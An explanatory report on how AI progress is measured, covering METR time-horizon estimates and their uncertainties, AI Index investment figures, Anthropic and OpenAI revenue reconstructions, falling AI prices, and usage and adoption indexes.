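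Models soon became too capable for the new suite to measure precisely. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and METR had often guessed how long they take humans. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long, so METR added its warning about estimates above 16 hours.

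METR's page also omits some of the best models. In May it had no estimates for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3, because METR has limited capacity and prioritizes models it is assessing for risk.

On November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated the series using much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If this means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, it fits the earlier data well. Two doublings from Opus 4.6's 12 hours would give 48 hours and take just over seven months.

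Models did much worse on tasks that require judgment. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning is easy to use when a program can check the answer, as in coding and math. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, because it can take months to learn whether the choice was good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, according to Newsroom America.

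These results make a 40-hour horizon weaker evidence of research ability. Many week-long projects begin with deciding what to do, and METR's ordinary tasks come with that decision already made.

### How wrong the levels could be

In a March 2026 note on its modeling assumptions, METR listed several reasons why its estimates for recent models might be too high. It had just corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which had penalized steep slopes and made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

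The shape of the curve causes a similar problem. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. Those failures flatten the fitted curve, which tends to raise the 50% horizon and lower the 80% one.

As a test, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. These results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. It is strange for a measure of capability to fall when results improve, though this matters less when a model rarely fails easy tasks.

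METR tried eleven alternatives to its standard fit. For Opus 4.6, reasonable choices changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. The version that best predicted results on task families left out of the fit used the same slope for every model. Differences between models' slopes may therefore be mostly noise, in which case a model's 80% horizon adds little to what its 50% horizon already shows.

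Models could also have seen 34 of the tasks in training, because those tasks are public. Leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 hours and 59 minutes to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from a few machine-learning research tasks. On one of them, Opus 4.5 failed every attempt and Opus 4.6 passed every attempt.

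Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR thinks the high scores are legitimate because Opus 4.6 is generally very good at optimization problems like these. Either way, a handful of tasks changed the estimate by almost five hours.

The human times are also imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates are within a factor of four. These errors probably inflate the horizons of the best models, because the tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be those whose times are too high. A rough correction lowers the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

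A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found an error in the opposite direction. METR averages only successful human attempts, although people who gave up or got the wrong answer might have needed much longer to succeed. Accounting for these failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, so it is unclear whether the published levels are too high or too low. I would treat any single horizon as uncertain by at least a factor of two, since METR's own confidence intervals often extend that far in each direction.

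The definition of the 80% horizon is also ambiguous. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) points out that it could refer to a task of average difficulty for its length or to a randomly chosen task of that length. Suppose a model's success rates on three one-hour tasks are 99%, 85% and 20%. It passes the 80% mark on the middle task, but its average over all three is 68%. The two definitions agree at 50%, so this criticism doesn't affect the headline figures.

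### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian and Nguyen dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from METR's data. They found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises fairly steadily outside that range. This is why going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is so much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 300.

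Their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's, mostly because they were more accurate for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these models, the new horizon lies outside METR's 95% confidence interval. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. So the criticism applies mainly to models from around the time of GPT-4, and gives little reason to doubt METR's figure for a model like Opus 4.6.

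Fithian and Nguyen also estimated each model's general ability on the tasks without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons, explaining 99.6% of the variation in their logarithms. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of relative ability even where its labels in minutes are misleading. Fithian and Nguyen did not dispute the exponential trend. METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the straight line on the chart comes from the data.

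### What could change the slope

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number moves the trend line up or down but doesn't change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler calculated that if METR's hired experts were all unusually fast or all unusually slow, by about as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that equals a little over four months of progress.

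Errors that affect only recent models change the slope, but not by much. GPT-4, from March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes in version 1.1, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours almost 35 months later. That is 7.7 doublings, or one every 4.5 months. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were 30% lower, the doubling time would be 4.9 months. With the 60% reduction that METR could not rule out, it would be 5.5 months, still shorter than the original seven.

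ErnestScribbler used the full dataset and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. One possible bias, still untested, is that METR had stronger people do the harder tasks, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short relative to the easy ones. In that case, the true horizon has grown faster than the chart shows.

The choice of tasks is a bigger source of doubt than the statistics. Version 1.1 shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, even though it used mostly the same models and many of the same tasks. That change is twice the largest one in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, which kept METR's tasks and varied only the treatment of human times. METR had no strict rule for choosing tasks, so another organization could reasonably have built a suite that gave a different doubling time.

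Developers may also be training models on the kinds of tasks METR tests. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) noted that the range of task lengths that mattered most for models at the time had only 14 tasks, mainly cybersecurity challenges and machine-learning problems. OpenAI has openly worked on both skills for its Codex coding models. A developer could benefit from training on similar tasks without seeing METR's private ones. Its models would really improve at cybersecurity and machine learning, but the trend would overstate progress in areas that developers care about less.

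METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different time horizons, which partly answers this objection. But those trends come from other benchmarks that also tend to use problems with checkable answers, so they are weak evidence about work that developers can't easily train on.

Extending the line into the future also assumes that difficulty keeps rising with human time at the same rate beyond the tasks Fithian and Nguyen analyzed, and they see no reason why it should. There could be another flat stretch between one week and one month, which models would cross quickly, or a steep one that would take them years. METR rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no sign of slowing, but that is only a reason to expect the trend to continue for a few more doublings.

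### Tidy tasks and hired experts

Nathan Witkin's essay *Against the METR Graph*, from January 2026, criticizes METR for using tidy tasks and relying on hired workers for the human completion times. METR accepts much of this. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that month that many people overstate the precision of the horizons and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support. Kwa still stood by the long-run slope, which he and his coauthors considered more important than the exact horizon of any one model.

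Using hired workers to time the tasks mainly affects the level of the time horizon, rather than its growth rate. These workers come to each task like new hires, so an experienced employee would probably be faster. If such an employee needed a third of the time, a 12-hour horizon would become 4 hours, a difference models would make up in less than six months at the current rate. The measured growth rate would be too high only if experience saved proportionally more time on long tasks than on short ones. That seems plausible for software, where knowing a large codebase matters more for a week-long project than for a five-minute fix, but METR's data aren't enough to tell.

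A more serious problem is that the tasks are tidy. METR's studies found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic test. An automatic test might accept code that lacks the documentation or quality a colleague would expect. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that developers' figures for their own internal work also give much shorter horizons than extrapolations of METR's trend.

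All of this is good evidence that METR's horizons overstate the length of real tasks that models can handle. It is much weaker evidence that progress on real tasks is slower, because models could be improving just as quickly from a lower starting point. The judgment tasks in the November update can't yet show which is true, because METR would have to repeat them with several generations of models to measure a rate.

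For some kinds of work, the time a task takes a human is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. METR excludes a benchmark from its main cross-domain analysis if, for more than half the models, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. It found only a weak relationship for questions about videos, where the question can be easy even if the clip is long. Fithian and Nguyen cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that also found human time a weak predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. For such work, tests of the job itself are a better guide to when AI could do it than the hours on METR's chart.

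## Investment, revenue, prices and the Stanford AI Index

Benchmarks and time horizons come from tests. Investment and revenue are a different kind of evidence, because investors and customers lose money when they misjudge what AI can do. Many of the most quoted financial figures come from the Stanford AI Index, which mostly compiles data that other organizations collect.

### Where the AI Index gets its numbers

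Stanford HAI credits seven outside organizations with supplying data for the 2026 AI Index, published in April. Epoch AI provides the records of notable models, and Quid, a business data company, the investment figures. The consulting firm McKinsey provides survey data on the share of organizations that use AI. Lightcast and LinkedIn cover jobs and skills, GitHub covers open-source software, and Zeki covers AI talent. For capability, the Index collects scores on public benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

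A figure in the Index is only as reliable as its supplier's definitions. For example, the Index reports that industry produced over 90% of notable frontier models in 2025. A model can count as notable in Epoch AI's database because it cost over $1 million to train, which few universities can afford, so the definition favors companies.

Copying can also add errors. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), Stanford HAI's own summary of the report, gives AI adoption in the United Arab Emirates as 54%, but the figure in the report is 64%.

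A yearly report works well for slow-moving series such as patents, but figures about the best models go out of date quickly. The Index reports that Anthropic's top model led the best Chinese model by 2.7% as of March 2026. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and the next edition probably won't appear until spring 2027.

Investment figures go out of date nearly as fast. Anthropic announced funding rounds of $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in May (Willison, 2026). Together they equal 28% of the Index's figure for worldwide private AI investment in 2025.

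### Kinds of money

Venture funding is money that investors pay for shares in young private companies, which can spend it whenever they like. The AI Index's term "corporate investment" is much broader. In earlier editions it covered private investment, mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings. When one company buys another, the money goes to the previous owners and doesn't pay for new chips or research.

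Capital spending is what companies pay for things they will use for years, such as buildings and chips. Revenue is what customers pay for a company's products over a stated period. Annualized revenue, or run rate, is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, usually by multiplying the latest month's revenue by 12.

The totals for 2025 depend heavily on the indicator used. Crunchbase, which tracks startups, reports far less private funding than the Index does, and the capital spending total comes from the filings of four large technology companies.

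| Measure | 2025 total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate investment (Stanford HAI) | $581.7 billion | Private investment plus deals such as takeovers |
| Private investment (Stanford HAI) | $344.7 billion | Investors' money for private AI companies |
| Private AI funding (Crunchbase) | about $211 billion | Funding rounds of companies that Crunchbase classifies as AI |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | about $376 billion | All their buildings and equipment, including Amazon's warehouses |

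The Index's corporate total includes private investment and probably most of Crunchbase's funding rounds. Adding both totals to the capital spending gives nearly $1.2 trillion, but that sum isn't meaningful because it probably counts those rounds twice. The Index's figure for private investment is 63% higher than Crunchbase's, most likely because the two define AI companies and funding rounds differently.

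Capital spending figures overlap with investment figures. Suppose investors put $10 billion into an AI developer, the developer pays it to a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company spends it on chips. The same $10 billion then appears as venture funding, as the cloud company's revenue and as capital spending.

Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, three times as much as in 2024, according to Dina (2026), *'We must pay Google the difference'*, which summarizes Reuters' reporting on a draft prospectus. Its largest commitments for the next seven to ten years are $111.1 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, and both companies have invested in Anthropic.

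Investment totals also give little indication of when a company will spend the money. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that by October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Capital spending is therefore a better guide to how much compute is coming. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the four companies' $376 billion would pay for at most about 10 GW.

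The Index also estimates that generative AI is worth $172 billion a year to US consumers. This figure measures how much they benefit from tools they often use for free, so it isn't comparable to revenue.

### Reconstructing revenue

Private companies don't have to publish their accounts, so Epoch AI collects figures from company announcements, executives' statements and press reports, many of which rely on leaks. It rates each figure "Confident" or "Likely", depending on the source and how specific the report is. Google doesn't report separate revenue for its AI models, so Epoch AI once estimated it by comparing web and app traffic for Gemini with traffic for ChatGPT and Claude.

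Epoch AI then converts the figures to yearly rates. Its *AI Companies Documentation* explains that, depending on what a company has disclosed, a record might contain the latest month's revenue times 12, the latest quarter's revenue times four, or the revenue for a full calendar year. These can be very different for a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue for 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, but its run rate at the end of the year was about $9 billion.

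One unusual month can also distort a run rate. Willison cites an anonymous report that a company spent half a billion dollars in one month because it hadn't limited its employees' use of Claude. That spending would add $6 billion to Anthropic's run rate.

Until recently, outsiders could hardly check such figures. On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing. It shows revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). The press had already reported revenue for both quarters. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gives a leaked figure of $4.8 billion for the first, and *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) covers the second. The two leaked figures add up to the total in the filing.

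The run rates that Anthropic announced or the press reported also fit the quarterly revenue fairly well:

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Revenue times four | Reported run rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.8 billion | $19 billion | $14 billion in February, $30 billion in early April |
| Second | $11.5 billion | $46 billion | $47 billion in May |
| Third | $16.8 billion | $67 billion | $65 billion at the end of July |

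The third quarter shows that extrapolating from a run rate can mislead. If Anthropic's revenue ran at $65 billion a year in July, it must have averaged only about $68 billion a year in August and September. The run rate had more than doubled between early April and the end of July, so this was an abrupt slowdown. Mowshowitz attributes it partly to stronger competition from OpenAI and expects growth to pick up again.

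Profit figures are even easier to misread. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but its operating loss was $693 million. Most of the net loss, $72.4 billion, was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that investors can convert into shares.

### When reports disagree

The reports about OpenAI are harder to reconcile. Mills (2026), writing in *Scoop* on September 29, put its annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged for two months. That would put the figure for the end of September almost $20 billion below Mills's.

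OpenAI's revenue for the third quarter was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. At a rate of $70 billion a year, September alone would have brought in $5.8 billion, leaving $4.2 billion for July and August together. That is a rate of about $25 billion a year, but You and Bye put OpenAI's run rate at over $40 billion in August. If September's rate was $50 billion, the rate for July and August was about $35 billion, which is much closer to their figure. So the $70 billion figure was probably either wrong or a measure of something else, such as signed contracts.

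The companies also count revenue differently. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and the platform's cut as a cost. OpenAI counts only what it receives from the platform. If a customer pays $100 and the platform keeps $15, Anthropic would report $100 of revenue and OpenAI would report $85.

Switching to OpenAI's accounting method would lower Anthropic's reported revenue by about 6% to 10%, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). Since nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud platforms, this suggests the platforms keep roughly 12% to 20% of those sales. The reduction is too small to explain Anthropic's lead in August, when its reported run rate was $65 billion and OpenAI's was $40 billion.

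### How Epoch AI's projection held up

In early 2026 Epoch AI extended the revenue trends of Anthropic and OpenAI, which were growing about tenfold and 3.4-fold a year. It projected that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in August 2026 at about $43 billion, with a 90% confidence interval for the date of February 2026 to April 2027. Anthropic overtook OpenAI by early April, when their run rates were $30 billion and about $24 billion, according to Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI*. Anthropic would still have been ahead under OpenAI's accounting method.

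The crossover fell within Epoch AI's interval, but the projection for Anthropic was much too low. Tenfold yearly growth from $9 billion at the end of 2025 would have given about $35 billion by the end of July, just over half the reported figure. Forecasts of slower growth were even further off. Epoch AI had seen weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed to sevenfold a year, which would have moved the crossover to December. Anthropic itself reportedly expected to grow fourfold or less in 2026, but its run rate had passed that level by May.

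You and Bye calculate that the two companies' combined run rate grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 7.5-fold in the first part of 2026. Quarterly revenue suggests that this acceleration didn't last. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was up nearly 50%, and the two companies' combined revenue rose from about $18 billion in the second quarter to about $27 billion in the third. That is between four- and fivefold growth a year, much like 2025. OpenAI's flat run rate in October and November points to a further slowdown, although its growth had already slowed once in 2026 and then recovered.

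Big customers can also move these series a lot. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so one customer's decision could look like a change in demand for AI.

### Three meanings of "price"

The price at a fixed level of performance is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given score. It falls whenever someone releases a cheaper model that reaches the same score. The price of the best model is what its developer charges per token, and it can stay the same or rise from one model to the next.

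What matters most to an employer is the cost of a finished task. If failed attempts have to be repeated, the average is:

cost per finished task = (price per token × tokens per attempt + cost of checking) ÷ success rate

Suppose a cheap model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time, while an expensive one costs $4 and succeeds 80% of the time. Ignoring the cost of checking, both cost $5 per finished task. If checking each attempt takes $10 worth of a person's time, the cheap model costs $55 per finished task and the expensive one $17.50.

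Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, estimates in Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8 can cost less per completed task than competing models with lower prices. The formula probably understates weak models' cost per completed task, because a model that fails a task once tends to fail it again.

### How fast prices fall

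Researchers measure the price of a fixed level of performance by picking a score, finding the cheapest model that reaches it at each date and fitting a trend to those prices. An early study by Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks, using prices per million tokens. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year, but the rates for other scores and benchmarks ranged from 9 to 900 per year.

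Prices per token can exaggerate how fast AI is getting cheaper, because a newer model may need many more tokens to reach the same score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead measured the price of running a whole benchmark, and found that the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models.

*The plunging price of thought*, by David Roodman and Luke Emberson, which Epoch AI presented in September 2026, gives the latest estimate. It found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance had fallen by about 47% a quarter over the past three years (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, October 8). At that rate, the cost of a task would fall about 13-fold in a year, from $100 to about $8.

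Roodman and Emberson conclude that AI is getting cheaper four times as fast as DNA sequencing did and 18 times as fast as lithium batteries. If these figures compare exponential rates of price decline, the price of AI halves about every three months, compared with about 13 months for sequencing and nearly five years for batteries. The comparison favors AI somewhat because its price data cover only about five years, while the others cover 21 to 81 years and include both slow and fast periods.

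Another reason for caution is that all these studies depend on benchmark scores. If a developer trains a small, cheap model to do well on a particular benchmark, the price of reaching that score falls further than the price of the underlying ability. For real work, the estimate that prices fall thirteenfold a year is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

### Why spending can rise anyway

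A company's AI bill can rise even as AI gets cheaper. Suppose a company pays $5 per million tokens for the best model and uses 200,000 tokens to fix a bug, which costs $1. A year later, another model could fix the same bug for about 8 cents. But the best model, still at $5 per million tokens, can now build a whole program using 10 million tokens. If the company uses the best model to build programs instead, each task costs $50.

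Gundlach and colleagues also found that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models, even though the price of reaching any given score was falling fast. A chart that shows the best scores without their cost therefore makes AI look more affordable than it is.

This also makes it hard to infer from revenue how much work AI does. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was about 13.5 times as high as a year earlier. If its customers had kept buying the same level of ability at prices that fell 13-fold, they would have bought about 175 times as much of it. But many of them moved to better and more expensive models, so the volume of work probably grew much less than that.

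## Usage and adoption indexes

Revenue shows what customers pay for AI, but not how many people use it or what they do with it. Usage means what people do with AI, such as writing code or asking for recipes. Adoption is the share of people or firms that use it at all, and intensity is how much each of them uses it. For a chatbot:

total messages = population × adoption × messages per user

Suppose 50 people in a village of 100 each send a chatbot one message a week. If they all start sending 20 a week, the number of messages rises 20-fold while adoption stays at 50%. If 30 newcomers then send one message a week each, adoption rises to 80%, but the average number of messages per user falls from 20 to about 13.

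ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, according to BGR's *What Do People Use ChatGPT For?* The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives the number of messages in its title. These figures imply about 25 messages per user per week. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that people were using ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task, so a count of users alone would understate its growth.

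### How Anthropic classifies conversations

The Anthropic Economic Index measures usage by counting conversations with Claude, so it can count the same person ten times in a day, and it excludes people who use only ChatGPT.

Anthropic's switch from one-week samples to daily ones matters because usage varies with the calendar. For the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations from February 5 to 12. In the newer data, personal conversations make up about 35% of chats on weekdays and almost 50% on weekends. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A one-week sample could miss that peak or make it look typical.

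Claude classifies the conversations, so staff don't have to read them. Anthropic (2026) explains in its January edition that Claude answers specific questions about each anonymized transcript, such as whether the conversation was for work and how much autonomy the user gave the AI. Anthropic then analyzes the combined answers.

With a large sample, chance has little effect on the results, but labeling errors can still distort them. If 5% of conversations involve coding and Claude mislabels 2% of the others as coding, the measured share will be almost 7%. A constant error does little harm to comparisons over time, but a new classifier can change the numbers even when people's use of AI has not changed.

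To connect conversations with jobs, Anthropic uses O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Claude matches each conversation to a task, and Anthropic assigns the conversation to the occupation whose workers typically do that task. In *The Anthropic Economic Index Report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) found more than 3,000 different tasks in conversations from November 2025, but the ten most common accounted for 24% of the conversations.

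This matching shows what kind of work Claude does, not who asked for it. A lawyer who gets help with a spreadsheet formula may count toward an office or computing job. Managers made up 23% of respondents to Anthropic's user survey, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, probably because managers mostly use Claude for other tasks.

Anthropic also separates automation from augmentation. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task with little or no further input ("translate this document") or only gives feedback on the result ("make it more casual"). It counts as augmentation if the user works on the task with Claude, learns from it or has it check their own work. The difference is slight, since both kinds can involve several rounds of changes. A conversation counted as automation doesn't mean that anyone lost work, because the user might never have paid a translator.

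On Claude.ai, the automated share rose from 41% in January 2025 to 49% in August, when it overtook augmentation, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). By November it had fallen to 45%. People may have delegated less, or they may have moved their most automated work to another product. If 500 of 1,000 chats are automated and 200 of the automated ones move elsewhere, the automated share of the remaining chats falls from 50% to 37.5%, even though people delegate as much as before.

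### What the June 2026 edition found

The latest edition compares how much people delegate to Claude in different products. A classifier rated how much Claude decided on its own, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks. The median blog post took 13 rounds in chat or Cowork but one human prompt in Claude Code.

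Claude Code sessions use Anthropic's more capable Opus models more often, 54% of the time compared with 10%. But among conversations that used the same mid-range model, Sonnet, the difference in autonomy was still 0.26 points. So delegation can increase because people switch products, even if the models don't improve. People who choose a coding agent may also already be more willing to delegate.

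Anthropic divided occupations into three equal groups by wage and found that conversations matched to the top group used about twice as many tokens as those matched to the bottom group. Users in the top group's conversations also took more turns, so they were still closely involved in the work. There were big exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used only a twentieth as many tokens. Token counts are therefore a poor measure of the value of any one job's work.

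The edition also includes a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, whose answers Anthropic linked to samples of their sessions. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Respondents who delegated more to AI also thought it could do more of their work, perhaps because they had seen it succeed or because they were already enthusiasts. The survey excluded infrequent users, and only 12% of respondents were women. Computer and mathematical workers made up about 30% of respondents but 4% of US employment. The respondents' expectations are therefore weak evidence about the average worker.

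### OpenAI's and Microsoft's reports

OpenAI published its first large study of ChatGPT usage in September 2025, with the Harvard economist David Deming among the researchers. They used AI to classify 1.5 million chats and did not read the chats themselves. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to over 70% in the year to June 2025, according to PPC Land.

The number of work messages sent to ChatGPT very likely grew even as their share fell from 47% to just under 30%. Total messages had to rise by more than about 60% to make up for the smaller share, and ChatGPT was growing fast.

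OpenAI's Signals series now extends to September 2026. Help with writing has fallen from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024, and practical advice is now the largest category at 28.1% (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Coding has fallen to 4.6%, but the data cover only accounts that individuals manage, excluding business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use. A programmer who moved from ChatGPT to Codex would lower the coding share even if they used AI for much more coding.

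Microsoft measures adoption instead, by scaling up from its own usage records. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that Microsoft gives countries with too little data their region's average. Several countries in sub-Saharan Africa therefore have identical values, which can't show whether one is ahead of its neighbors.

Microsoft estimated AI adoption among the world's working-age population at 18.8% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 17.8% in the first, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The US figure rose 1.7 percentage points, from 31.3% to 33.0%, compared with 1 point worldwide. The word "stalls" in the title of MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) is accurate only for the US rank, which stayed at 21st.

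Microsoft also reports a widening gap between the richer Global North and the Global South. It put adoption at 24.7% in the North and 14.1% in the South in the second half of 2025, and at 28.8% and 16.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The gap grew from 10.6 to 12.6 percentage points, but adoption in the North was about 1.8 times as high as in the South in both periods.

### Why the AI Index gives both 53% and 28.3%

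The AI Index reports that generative AI reached 53% adoption in three years, and a few lines later it ranks the United States 24th in the world at 28.3%. The 53% is probably not a global average, though it looks like one beside the US figure. SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote that 53% of the world's population now uses generative AI regularly, which would be over four billion people, about six times ChatGPT's weekly users in mid-2025.

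Both figures describe the United States. The 53% comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, which covers people aged 18 to 64, through a tracker run at Harvard. The 28.3% is Microsoft's estimate, which Stanford HAI wrongly describes as based on a survey.

| Figure | Population | Source | What counts as use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | US, ages 18–64, 2025 | Real-Time Population Survey | People say they use generative AI |
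| 28.3% | US, ages 15–64, second half of 2025 | Microsoft | Use of selected AI sites and apps, estimated from usage records |
| 16.3% | World, ages 15–64, second half of 2025 | Microsoft | The same |

On Microsoft's measure, the US was well above the world average. But the survey's estimate of 53% is nearly twice Microsoft's, though both cover almost the same group of people. The difference in ages explains little of the gap. People aged 15 to 17 are about 6% of Americans aged 15 to 64, so even if none of them used AI, including them would lower the survey's estimate only to about 50%.

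Most of the gap probably comes from how the two sources detect use. People can tell a survey about any AI product on any device. Microsoft counts only certain websites and apps, and leaves out AI features inside other software, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026). Microsoft also has to estimate use that its own platforms don't record, including much of the use on phones. The survey's estimate could be too high, since people who answer online surveys may use more technology than average.

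The survey probably gives a more accurate estimate of the share of Americans who use generative AI at all. Microsoft's series is more useful for comparing countries or tracking changes because it applies one method everywhere, but small differences in rank mean little. A GeekWire column called the US position the report's one surprising number, but another half a percentage point would have moved the US from 24th to 20th, past Taiwan, Poland, Germany and Denmark.

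The AI Index also uses the 53% figure to show that generative AI spread faster than the personal computer or the internet, counting from 1981 for computers, 1995 for the internet and 2022 for generative AI. The comparison describes speed fairly, but a household had to buy a computer in the 1980s, while anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. Fast adoption is therefore weaker evidence of economic impact for generative AI than it was for computers.

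### Polls, business surveys and card spending

Outside measures can cover many companies' products at once. Epoch AI's polling suggests that intensity of use is rising quickly. Stewart reports in *The Epoch Brief* of October 8 that near-daily AI use has more than doubled. This is more informative to a forecaster than a rise in the number of people who have tried a chatbot, because someone who uses AI nearly every day has probably found something it does well.

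Epoch AI also has a ChatGPT usage explorer, built on metadata (information about a message, such as when someone sent it, rather than its text) from 8.3 million messages. At mid-2025 rates, ChatGPT handled that many messages in about five minutes, and 6,400 average users would send that many in a year. How well such a dataset represents ChatGPT's users depends much more on how many people are in it, and how they came to be included, than on the number of messages.

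*How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an OECD analysis, uses web traffic data from the analytics company Similarweb. These data allow comparisons between competing chatbots, but they don't show what visitors asked or whether the answers were useful.

Figures for businesses vary even more than those for people. In a McKinsey survey that the AI Index cites, 88% of organizations used AI in 2025. The Census Bureau's survey found that fewer than a fifth of US businesses were using it at the end of that year. McKinsey's respondents come from many countries and include many large companies, and McKinsey counts any organization that regularly uses AI in at least one business function. Most US businesses are small, and the Census question covers only the past two weeks.

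Counting firms rather than workers can greatly change an adoption rate. In a hypothetical economy of 90 firms with 5 employees each and 10 firms with 500 each, if 9 of the small firms and 6 of the large ones use AI, the adoption rate is 15% of firms, but those firms employ 56% of the workers. Neither figure measures how many of these workers use AI themselves. The Census survey is the better guide to the share of firms using AI.

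Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and bill payment, publishes an index of how many of its business customers pay for AI products. Payments are strong evidence that a firm thought AI was worth buying, and the data arrive quickly. But the index misses free tools, subscriptions that employees buy themselves, and AI that comes with other software. It also counts subscriptions that nobody uses. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of businesses, and technology firms are probably overrepresented, so the index's trend is more useful than its level.

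### The limits of a developer's own data

A developer's index covers only that developer's customers. If Anthropic wins programmers from OpenAI, coding could rise in Anthropic's index and fall in OpenAI's without any change in how much coding people do with AI. Combining the two indexes wouldn't fully solve the problem, because Anthropic counts conversations, OpenAI counts messages, and each company chooses its own categories.

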